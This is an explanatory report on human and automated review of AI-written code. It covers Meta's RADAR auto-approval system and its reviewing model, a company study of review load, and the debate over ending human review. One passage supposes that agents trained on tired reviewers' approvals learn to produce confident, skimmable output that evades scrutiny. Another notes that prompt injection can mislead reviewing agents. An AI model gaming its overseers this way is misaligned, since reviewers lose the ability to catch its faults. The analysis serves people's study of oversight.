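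The `dev-tools` group saves more reviews, but it puts unrelated updates in one pull request. If it contains 16 updates, each with an independent 3% chance of breaking the tests, there is a 39% chance that at least one will break them. A single failure holds up the other 15. Someone in a hurry may then leave the pull request open for weeks, and the next round of updates will make it larger.

Automated testing can find the faulty update without using a reviewer's time. It first tests eight of the 16 updates together, without the other eight. If the test fails, the fault is in that group; otherwise, it is in the other eight. Repeatedly halving the group that contains the fault finds a single faulty update in four runs, and a fifth run confirms that the remaining 15 work together. The method needs more runs if several updates are faulty, and its results can be misleading if two updates fail only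 in combination.

Once the team knows which package is causing the problem, it can list that package under `exclude-patterns` in Dependabot's configuration. Dependabot then proposes that update in a separate pull request, and the rest of the group can go ahead. In Renovate, a team can do much the same by changing the rule that assigns packages to groups.

Human review of these updates is weak even when the group is small. The pull request usually shows little more than changed version numbers, while the code that changed is in someone else's repository. A malicious release of one package looks like any other line and will probably pass the project's tests. Dangerous updates are also rare, so reviewers have little reason to expect one. Both tools support a fixed delay of a few days before adopting new releases, which gives the wider community time to discover a bad one and does not depend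 on the reviewer's attention. Urgent security fixes need an exception to the delay, and putting them in a separate pull request prevents a broken code formatter update from holding them up.

### Rules for grouping an agent's changes

The evidence supports some rules for grouping better than others.

- Separate changes that serve different purposes. Di Biase and colleagues found fewer false alarms with this arrangement and no clear loss in bugs found, though in a small study.
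- Keep a change together with the code needed to judge it, even if that makes the group larger. This is an inference from the bugs that reviewers can find only by combining several parts of the code.
- Limit a group to what the reviewer has time to read. The experiment by Baum and colleagues supports smaller changes, but no study here establishes a best number of files or commands.
- Show the changes with the most serious possible consequences first. Fregnan and colleagues showed that position can matter, but the benefit of sorting by risk is an inference.
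- Ask for a separate decision on any rare, irreversible action, such as deleting a production database, instead of listing it among 39 routine changes. This is an inference from the low-prevalence effect.
- Let the reviewer choose when to start and when to take a break, unless the action is urgent. Mammography and baggage screening support this for trained specialists, and its application to developers is an inference.
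- Let the reviewer remove one item and accept the rest, provided the automated checks run again on what remains. The case for this rests on arithmetic, and the second run matters because the remaining changes may have depended on the one removed.

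## Meta's system for landing low-risk code without a human reviewer

Meta now lets some code changes, called diffs, land in its shared codebase without a human reviewer. Its system, RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), is a clearing check. Diffs that pass every stage can land, and the rest go to a person.

This was a large change from the rule that Meta (2022) had described as "every diff must be reviewed, without exception". *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of significant lines per diff landed by people had risen 105.9% in a year. Diffs per developer had risen 51%, and the paper attributes over 80% of that growth to AI agents. If both increases describe the same diffs, each developer was producing about three times as many lines for colleagues to read. The share of diffs reviewed within 24 hours was falling, and some large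 groups had thousands waiting for review.

### From proposal to landing

Many of the diffs that RADAR handles come from RACER, Meta's agent for routine code changes. RACER works from runbooks, each a set of saved instructions for one kind of job, such as removing code that no longer runs. It was landing about 3,000 diffs a week, 59% of them without human revisions.

Suppose a runbook proposes deleting a function that nothing uses. The diff goes through six stages:

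1. **Source.** RADAR identifies the runbook and checks its safety record and daily limit.
2. **Eligibility.** Fixed rules exclude open-source code, code covered by US financial-reporting law, and code that needs additional reviews.
3. **Risk score.** A model ranks the diff by how likely it is to cause a production incident.
4. **Model-based review.** A language model reads the code and sorts each change into safe or risky categories.
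5. **Deterministic validation.** The diff has to pass automated checks such as builds and tests.
6. **Delay.** The diff waits for a set period, during which a person can still reject it.

The reviewing model accepts a diff only if every change fits a safe category, such as formatting or added logging, and it rates its confidence at least 8 out of 10. Any sign of a bug, a security weakness or high complexity sends the diff to a person. Adams and colleagues do not report how often the model is right when it gives an 8, so the error rate at that threshold is unknown.

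The paper also doesn't report how long the delay is or how often anyone uses it to reject a diff. RADAR has reviewed as many as 25,000 diffs in a day, so a lack of objections to a diff is weak evidence that a person looked at it.

Diffs written by people go through a different process. The author must have an eligible role and be in an on-call rotation, which makes them answerable for problems in running software. If the diff passes the checks, the author can land it immediately and a colleague reviews it later. Diffs that meet stricter criteria skip the later review too. The author can always choose to wait for a human reviewer.

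### How the Diff Risk Score ranks changes

Meta built the Diff Risk Score to loosen its code freezes, in which some teams stopped landing changes during periods such as the holiday shopping season. Meta (2025) reports that during one partner event in 2024, the score let developers land over 10,000 changes that a freeze would have blocked.

*Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) compares several models for computing the score, all trained on past diffs labelled by whether they had caused serious incidents. The model already in use was a logistic regression, a simple statistical formula based on about a dozen facts, such as how many files a diff changes and whether earlier changes to those files caused incidents. The best new model was a language model that reads the diff's title, test plan and code. It predicts either 0 (no incident) or 1 (incident), and the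 score is the probability it gives to 1.

That probability is useful for ranking diffs, but it isn't the actual chance of an incident. Incidents are so rare that Abreu and colleagues rebalanced the training data to include one incident-causing diff for every five others, whereas only about one diff in 600 caused an incident in the test data. RADAR therefore sets its thresholds by percentile, so P20 admits the 20% of diffs with the lowest scores.

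| Threshold | Default use in RADAR | Diffs admitted out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| P5 | Diffs written by people | 50 |
| P20 | AI sources not on the approved list | 200 |
| P50 | Approved runbooks with a strong safety record | 500 |

People face the strictest threshold, presumably because a runbook makes one kind of change and a person can make any kind.

Parts of Meta can set their own thresholds. According to one passage in the RADAR paper, one organisation's threshold for automated sources is so loose that the organisation effectively relies on the reviewing model alone. According to another, the P50 limit applies to the same organisation's approved runbooks. It is therefore unclear how many of RADAR's diffs the score filtered.

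Other companies use similar scores more cautiously. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026), a study at Amazon's Prime Video, proposes using one only to flag risky changes for human review. Changes with low scores would still go through the usual process, so a mistake by the model would do less harm.

### Trust based on the source's record

A runbook's diffs can land without review only if, over the previous 60 days, the runbook caused no incidents, had few diffs reverted (undone after landing) or rejected by people, and landed some minimum number of diffs. Two runbooks that make identical changes can therefore get different treatment if one has a history of reverts. Meta permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused incidents or that target sensitive areas.

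A clean record is weak evidence that a runbook is safe if the runbook has landed only a few diffs. Suppose a runbook's diffs are as risky as the average diff in the test data from Abreu and colleagues. The runbook would have a 36% chance of going 60 days without an incident if it landed 10 diffs a day, and almost no chance if it landed 2,000 a day. Adams and colleagues do not publish the minimum number of diffs, so outsiders cannot judge how demanding the requirement is.

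A new runbook also builds its record while people still review its diffs. Reviewers may have stopped changes that would have caused incidents, so a clean record may partly reflect their work. The rejection rate helps show whether this happened, but it becomes less informative once most of the runbook's diffs land without human review.

Daily caps limit the damage if any of these judgements is wrong. They range from 10 to 2,000 diffs per runbook, and only runbooks with established records get the higher caps. If a trusted runbook starts producing bad changes, for example after an update to its model, the cap restricts how many can land before someone notices.

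PyTorch, an open-source machine-learning project that began at Meta, announced plans in May for its own version of RADAR, which would instead be "predicated on trust of the author" (PyTorch, 2026). Only maintainers who can already approve changes to the files in question would be eligible. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reports that the resulting system, GreenLight, is now in use.

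PyTorch's guidelines also expect authors to read every line of AI-written code they submit. If they do, GreenLight removes the second human reader, but the author has still read the code. A RACER diff may have no human reader.

### Approving a transformation once

Meta also makes large-scale edits with codemods, programs that apply the same kind of change throughout a codebase. Suppose an engineer writes one to replace an old logging call, `log(message, level)`, with `logger.write(level, message)`, and it produces 500 diffs. At one minute per diff, a reviewer would need more than eight hours to read them all, and would be checking the same substitution in nearly every one.

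If the codemod is deterministic, meaning that it follows fixed rules and uses no language model, Meta can review the codemod itself and then accept all its diffs. RADAR does not score each diff's risk or send it to the reviewing model. This is a form of batch review, because one decision covers all 500 diffs, including any the codemod has not yet produced. If reviewing the codemod takes an hour, the reviewer saves more than seven hours.

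Reviewing the codemod may also work better than reviewing each diff. Suppose the codemod changes every function named `log`, including one that calculates logarithms, and so turns `log(x, 10)` into a meaningless logging call. A reviewer who reads the codemod can see that it matches functions by name alone and ask what else has that name. Someone reading the diffs one by one might approve 300 correct edits before reaching the first bad one, and might not be reading closely by then.

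But if the reviewer of the codemod misses a problem, the problem affects every place where the name appears. Tests and type checks might catch this particular mistake, since the surrounding code expects a number. RADAR's daily caps would not limit its spread, because they apply to runbooks and not to deterministic codemods.

Approving a model-written transformation only once would be much riskier. A person can review the prompt, but the prompt does not fully determine the edits. The model may handle a pattern correctly in 40 files and then change the code's behaviour in the next. RADAR therefore applies the risk score and model-based review to every diff from an AI codemod. The reviewing model could still miss the same kinds of errors as the model that wrote the code, and Adams and colleagues do not say how closely the two models are related.

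### Low incident rates and the selection problem

When Adams and colleagues wrote their paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 diffs and landed 331,720 of them (62%). If each landed diff took five minutes to read, people would have needed about 27,600 hours to read them all. The actual saving is uncertain because the paper has no measurements of reviewers' time, and people may still have reviewed some human-written diffs after they landed.

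The diffs that RADAR reviewed had one-third the revert rate of other diffs and one-fiftieth the incident rate. RADAR selects diffs that seem safe, so these diffs should cause fewer incidents than the rest even if the review adds nothing. The lower rates are therefore not strong evidence for automated review.

In the test data from Abreu and colleagues, the half of the diffs that the logistic regression ranked as riskier contained 84.6% of those that caused incidents. With the best language model, the figure was 88.5%. The safer half therefore had between about one-fifth and one-eighth the incident rate of the riskier half. These diffs dated from 2023, when Meta still required human review for everything, so the difference reflects selection alone and not any effect of RADAR.

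One-fiftieth is a much larger gap, but RADAR also selects diffs by source and type of change. Abreu and colleagues point out that a diff that only adds comments can never cause an incident. If nine-tenths of RADAR's diffs were that harmless and the rest had one-eighth the incident rate of non-RADAR diffs, RADAR's overall rate would be one-eightieth of the non-RADAR rate. That is lower than the one-fiftieth Meta reports, even without any benefit from the review. The paper's statistical tests show that the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, but they cannot separate the effect of selection from the effect of review.

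The low incident rate is still good news, because a clearing check is supposed to select low-risk diffs. If RADAR handled half of all diffs at one-fiftieth the incident rate of the others, its diffs would account for only about 2% of incidents. The revert rate is less reassuring, since by the same calculation RADAR's diffs would account for a quarter of all reverts. Ordinary faults seem to get through more often than serious ones, which makes sense because Meta trained the risk score to predict incidents.

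Both rates are also calculated per diff reviewed, although only landed diffs can cause incidents or need reverting. If all the incidents and reverts came from the 331,720 diffs that RADAR landed, the rates per landed diff would be 1.6 times as high. Assuming that nearly all other diffs landed, RADAR's incident rate would then be about 1/31 of theirs, and its revert rate just over half of theirs. The paper does not explain what happened to the remaining 203,570 reviewed diffs. Some presumably landed after human review, and if so, the published rates reflect people's decisions as well as RADAR's.

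Revert rates can also undercount faults, because someone has to notice a problem before reverting the change, and fewer people look at code that lands without review. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that developers may fix a fault without declaring an incident or reverting anything.

The paper's most direct evidence about human review is in a footnote. Experts examined every incident, and the footnote seems to mean they thought a human reviewer would have caught none of them. If so, removing the reviewer did not cause those incidents. If the incident rate was the same as in the earlier test data, the experts had only about 18 incidents to examine. The paper gives no details of their method, and their judgement does not cover faults that never became incidents.

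### A looser threshold and faster closing

Meta also relaxed a risk threshold from P25 to P50, after which RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible diffs. Adams and colleagues conclude that the change increased the number of approvals without making the code less safe, but do not give the earlier approval rate. They also acknowledge that other parts of the system may have changed at the same time.

The safety evidence is weaker still, because the paper gives only overall revert and incident rates for all 535,290 diffs, not separate rates before and after the change. If a fifth of the diffs came after the change and their incident rate doubled, the overall rate would rise by only a fifth. The incident rate for diffs between P25 and P50 would be more useful, since those are the diffs the new threshold admitted.

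The evidence for an earlier success with the risk score has a similar weakness. Mockus, Abreu and colleagues (2025) report in *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* that 42% more diffs landed during one winter freeze than during the previous year's, while outages fell by 52%. The score probably helped by holding back risky diffs, but changes in Meta's testing, staffing or products over the year may also have contributed.

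The paper's figures on speed are also hard to interpret. Adams and colleagues report that RADAR reduced the median time from publishing a diff to closing it by "over 330%", but a time can't fall by more than 100%. They may mean that human-reviewed diffs took 330% longer, so a diff that took 10 hours with human review would take about 2.3 hours with RADAR, a reduction of 77%. If they mean that human-reviewed diffs took 3.3 times as long, the reduction is 70%.

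The time that diffs spent waiting for and undergoing review fell by only 35%. If these figures were averages, that cut would explain less than half of the 77% reduction in time to close, even if review had taken up all of that time. The figures are medians, which don't add up the way averages do, but the gap suggests that much of the difference came from something other than faster review. RADAR's diffs may have been easier to finish. The paper describes its method as a comparison of changes over time between groups, which could partly correct for this, but it does not publish the full model.

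It is also unclear whether reviewers used the time they saved to give risky diffs more attention. Adams and colleagues hope so, but did not measure it. Reviews also help developers learn about each other's code, and some of that learning is lost when code lands without review. The paper mentions a network analysis that found this loss acceptable so far, but does not include the results.

### What a randomised trial or a blind audit would add

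A randomised trial could avoid the selection problem. Meta could take diffs that RADAR was about to land and send a random half of them to a human reviewer as well. Both groups would have passed the same filters, so any difference in later faults would show what the reviewer added.

Meta already runs trials of this kind on risky diffs. In *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues randomly assigned over 15,000 diffs from the riskiest 5% to either the usual process or one with an additional reviewer and a warning before landing. In the second group, 13% more diffs were abandoned and about 10% more ended below the high-risk threshold, while processing time rose by less than half a percent. These outcomes only suggest better review, because a lower risk score does not necessarily mean fewer incidents.

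Incidents would also be an impractical outcome measure for a trial of RADAR. If RADAR's incident rate is one-fiftieth of the rate in the earlier test data, detecting a halving of that rate would take about 1.4 million diffs in each group. Reverts are probably more common. If 1% of diffs were later reverted, about 4,700 in each group would be enough to detect a halving. Meta could also get an answer sooner by counting the real faults that reviewers found before landing.

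To measure whether RADAR helps reviewers with the rest of their queue, Meta would have to introduce it to randomly chosen teams, then compare how well and how quickly teams with and without it reviewed the diffs that RADAR would not land. A trial that randomized individual diffs would not show this, because the same reviewers would handle diffs from both groups.

A blind audit would take fewer resources and could find faults that never lead to a revert, such as code that works but is hard to maintain. Reviewers would judge a random sample of landed diffs without knowing which ones RADAR had approved. The sample should include similar diffs approved by people, because METR's study of maintainers showed that reviewers disagree even about good code.

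North (2026), in *Review is the bottleneck now*, describes a partial version of such an audit at the software company Rewind. For a week, an AI reviewer posted verdicts on pull requests but could not approve them. It then began approving low-risk ones. People who also reviewed pull requests it had approved agreed with it about 99% of the time, but they could see its verdict, and the pull requests were not a random sample. As with permission prompts, a high approval rate does not show that people read carefully.

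An audit therefore also needs some diffs with known faults, to measure how many the auditors catch. If the auditors would notice every serious fault and found none in 300 randomly chosen diffs from RADAR, Meta could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of RADAR's diffs had one. If they caught only half of the known faults, that upper limit would rise to about 2%.

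## What happens to human review when AI doubles the volume of code

Meta built RADAR to decide which changes could land without a human reviewer. At a company without such a system, reviewers may receive more code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows one company through this change, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

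The company sells software to other businesses and has several hundred engineers. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set them the goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company put no limit on spending on AI coding tools. In April 2026, the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025. AI probably accounts for only part of this rise. The researchers' main estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46, after allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month.

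### Where the extra pull requests went

The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. The table combines the published shares with the growth in volume to show what happened for every 100 pull requests in early 2025. The counts are approximate because they assume the starting shares applied then.

| | Share at the start | Share at the end | Number at the start | Number at the end |
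|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed and commented | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50% | 47% | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 |
| All pull requests | 100% | 100% | 100 | 310 |

The share of pull requests that received automated review, with or without human review, rose from about 19% to 84%. It overtook the share that received human review soon after the company set its target.

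The median reviewer kept commenting in about three reviews a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. The number of pull requests with a human comment grew about as fast as the number of reviewers, which suggests that each person had a fairly fixed capacity for careful review. The remaining growth was in pull requests that were approved without comment or not reviewed at all. A reviewer can read a sound change carefully and approve it without comment, but there was also more to read in each pull request, as the typical one had grown from 35 lines to 61.

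Careful review also stayed slow. Among merged pull requests that received a human comment, the slowest tenth took at least about 63 hours from first commit to merge before the surge, at least 114 hours at the worst point in 2025, and at least 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall times recovered because more changes bypassed this kind of review. Late in the study, the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval.

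### Two readings of the flat revert rate

He and colleagues found no sign that more faults were now getting through, as would be expected if human review had been stopping many of them. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Developers who submitted AI-written pull requests were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix within a week than those who submitted other pull requests, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so they seem to have been busier in general rather than just with repairs.

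The revert rate may have stayed flat because the lost scrutiny was adding little. Earlier research at Microsoft supports this, finding that reviewers mostly comment on style and small improvements and seldom catch deep logic errors. The company may also have removed human review from the changes that needed it least, while automated reviewers took over some of the work. The flat revert rate would then show that code needs less human review, not that it needs none.

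Reverts may also be too coarse a measure, or the study may have ended too early. As at Meta, developers may repair faults without reverting anything, and bug fixes did increase. The researchers estimate that bug fixes per developer rose to 2.6 times their earlier level while all pull requests per developer rose to 1.8 times, which would raise the share of bug fixes from about 14% to 20%. Some of this increase may come from AI tools writing clearer titles, which would make fixes easier to count. The data also do not show whether the fixes repaired new code or old. Still, this is the figure hardest to reconcile with the view that the missing reviews did no harm.

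The comparison of follow-up fixes is a weak test too. For about 45% of pull requests, the author opened a bug fix in the same repository within a week, so many of these fixes were probably unrelated to the earlier change. The comparison also can't show what happens when a change no longer gets human review, because the AI-written and other pull requests it compares were about equally likely to get one.

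AI's share of pull requests reached about 90% only near the end of the study. Code that is verbose or hard to maintain might cause no trouble for a year, so some problems may not have appeared before the study ended. The evidence makes a sudden collapse in quality unlikely, as He and colleagues conclude, but it doesn't establish that the lost reviews were worthless.

### The case for ending routine human review

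Opinion is sharply divided on how to respond, and *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes the extremes. The company StrongDM instructs its agents that people must not review the code, while guidelines from the Debian project and the security organisation OWASP require human review of every pull request.

Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues for replacing mandatory human review with review by agents. He makes three claims:

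- Agents can serve every stated goal of review more cheaply and at higher volume than people. They can read the whole file, its history and its tests, then fix a problem and rerun the tests without waiting for anyone.
- Having agents write code and people review it is a dead end. The code looks plausible and the tests pass, so people approve it without real scrutiny, and the queue grows as agents write faster.
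- The costs of human review now exceed its benefits. Developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their working hours on it, and each improvement in agents leaves fewer faults for a person to find.

Monperrus would have an independent agent review each change and call in a person if the agent is uncertain or the change crosses a set risk threshold. He keeps human approval for high-risk changes, new architectural choices, regulated code for which a named person must bear legal responsibility, and changes that depend on requirements no agent has seen. His target is the routine majority of changes, such as small features, bug fixes and dependency updates.

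The second claim fits He and colleagues' study of a company where reviewers handled much of the growth by approving code without comment. But it is a better argument against overloading reviewers than against having them. The first claim has weaker support. Monperrus presents no new experiment, and much of his evidence is agents' success on SWE-bench, which tests their ability to repair code rather than judge it. In METR's study, maintainers would have rejected about half of the agent patches that passed the benchmark's tests. The two studies he cites for the quality of automated review comments date from 2022 and 2023, so they provide little evidence for or against current agents' ability to review code.

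He recommends using several different models, and specialised ones for security, to limit shared blind spots. He also accepts that prompt injection could mislead a reviewing agent and that nobody has fully solved this problem. An organisation that removed its human reviewers would therefore need some other protection against a hostile contributor.

### How overseeing agents can wear people down

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, also doubt that requiring a person's approval makes a system safe, because, they write, "oversight degrades the overseer". People who supervise an automated system get less practice at the task and lose track of what the system is doing, so they are least prepared when it fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983.

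Bad oversight may then make the agents worse. Developers can train agents on people's approvals. If tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, this training could teach agents to produce more of it, which would give later reviewers even less reason to look closely.

Mitchell and colleagues want developers and employers to design the work around what people can do. Their remedies include batch review and automated pre-checks. Neither maintains a reviewer's skills, so they also propose regular work without AI, rotation between tasks, and having reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's. The reviewer should not benefit from approval.

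This is a position paper, and its evidence comes mostly from other kinds of work, from small studies, and from people's accounts of their own experience. No experiment has followed code reviewers for long enough to show that supervising agents makes them worse at it. The proposed remedies are also largely untested on agents, and some early evidence suggests that people dislike systems designed to stop them from relying too heavily on AI.

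Monperrus and Mitchell's group agree that a person who approves an agent's work all day with little scrutiny provides little protection, but they disagree about whether to remove that person or change the job. Monperrus's plan still depends on people for the hardest decisions, and developers who no longer read routine changes may not know the system well enough to judge the rare one that an agent escalates. He expects them to become better at specifying requirements and judging whole systems, and suggests pair programming and mentoring to spread knowledge. Whether that would be enough is probably the most important open question in this dispute.

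### Finding faults, sharing knowledge and holding someone accountable

The effect on human review also depends on what a team wants from it. Pre-checks are most useful for finding faults, but developers don't regard a pass as sufficient. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries about changes that had passed their automated checks. For a refactor, which reorganises code without changing what it does, 52.3% would probably accept a human-written version without further explanation, but only 19.7% would accept an AI-written one. The AI question always came second and mentioned human explanation, so the true effect of authorship may be smaller than this gap suggests. The developers' caution is reasonable because tests can miss a lot.

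Programmers also learn from the comments on their code, and reviewers learn how the software is changing. In the survey by Newman and colleagues at a large software company, 62% of respondents said that review now feels less like mentoring, and 19% disagreed. Fewer (43%) said that it had become less useful for understanding the codebase, and 38% disagreed. One engineer did not want to automate his reviews fully because they were "my main mechanism for understanding what's happening in the product".

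A pre-check can summarize a change or explain unfamiliar code. Monperrus argues that this spreads knowledge more reliably than a busy colleague's comments do. That may be true for facts about the code, but an explanation helps only if someone reads it. He concedes that teams could lose the informal conversations through which people pick up unwritten knowledge.

Accountability is harder to automate. Monperrus's list of the goals of review covers faults, style, knowledge and team awareness, and he discusses accountability only as an objection. He replies that ethical scrutiny belongs in setting requirements and monitoring software after release. Those may be better stages for asking whether a feature invades users' privacy, but his reply does not settle who must explain a particular change when it causes harm.

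In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 41.8% of respondents wanted evidence, before reviewing an AI-written change, that a known person would maintain it. A pre-check can reject any pull request that has no named owner, but it can't make that owner understand the code, and it can't be held responsible for the change.

However, the accountable person need not be the reviewer. Many of Rahman's respondents looked to the person who submitted the code for accountability. If that person understands the code and will repair it, a team could drop the second reader and still have someone answerable. A colleague's silent approval adds a second name but may add no understanding. Removing it would weaken accountability only slightly if the author meets those conditions, but greatly if the author only forwarded what an agent wrote. Such forwarding may be getting more common. In Newman's survey, 49% of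 respondents said authors were more often unable to explain or justify a change than before AI-assisted coding, while 26% said this happened less often.

### What practitioners say helps

Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers, mostly people with heavy review loads, and received usable survey responses from 2,590 others in July and August 2026. Most (71%) said their reviews now focused more on questions such as design and intent. But 47% said it had become more common for them to review less thoroughly than they wanted to, while 19% said it had become less common.

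Respondents chose the two most helpful changes to their team's practices from those they had used or seen.

| Practice | Had used or seen it | Put it in their top two |
|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own change before submitting it, with or without AI | 41% | 27% |
| Authors explain their intent and decisions | 36% | 26% |
| The team writes down unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
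| Managers encourage or reward review | 27% | 16% |
| A change must be ready, for example with a passing build, before anyone reviews it | 41% | 15% |

The most popular practices move work from the reviewer to the author or to software. This doesn't necessarily reduce total human effort, but the author can often take a minute to supply context that a reviewer would need an hour to reconstruct. Rahman and colleagues found similar preferences. Before reviewing an AI-written change, 66.5% of their respondents wanted passing tests and 56.9% wanted a clear description. Their most common reason for putting off a review was a vague, AI-generated description (64.9%).

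Some respondents wanted evidence suited to the risk instead of a general demand for tests. They suggested a trial run and a plan for reversing the change when it affects a database, and screen reader test results when it affects a web page's accessibility. Software can confirm that this evidence is present before a reviewer looks at the change, but a person may still need to judge whether the trial run was realistic.

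Using AI to review code was not enough to relieve the pressure. Most respondents thought it had made their reviews better (78%) and faster (68%), but those who used it found it slightly harder to keep up with the volume than those who did not, probably because people with long queues are more inclined to try it. After relying on AI, 46% worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient.

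Only 21% had started grouping related reviews or did so more than before, and grouping ranked last of eight ways to manage attention. The highest-rated were concentrating on the most important parts of a change and setting aside more time. The differences in rank were fairly small, and all these results measure what people found helpful, not whether they caught more faults.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

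Human oversight will be a legal duty for some AI systems however this dispute turns out. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. The system must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules barely address whether a person can realistically do all this at every decision.

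The high-risk category covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so a coding agent does not fall within it just because it writes software. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for systems in the Act's list of high-risk uses, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.
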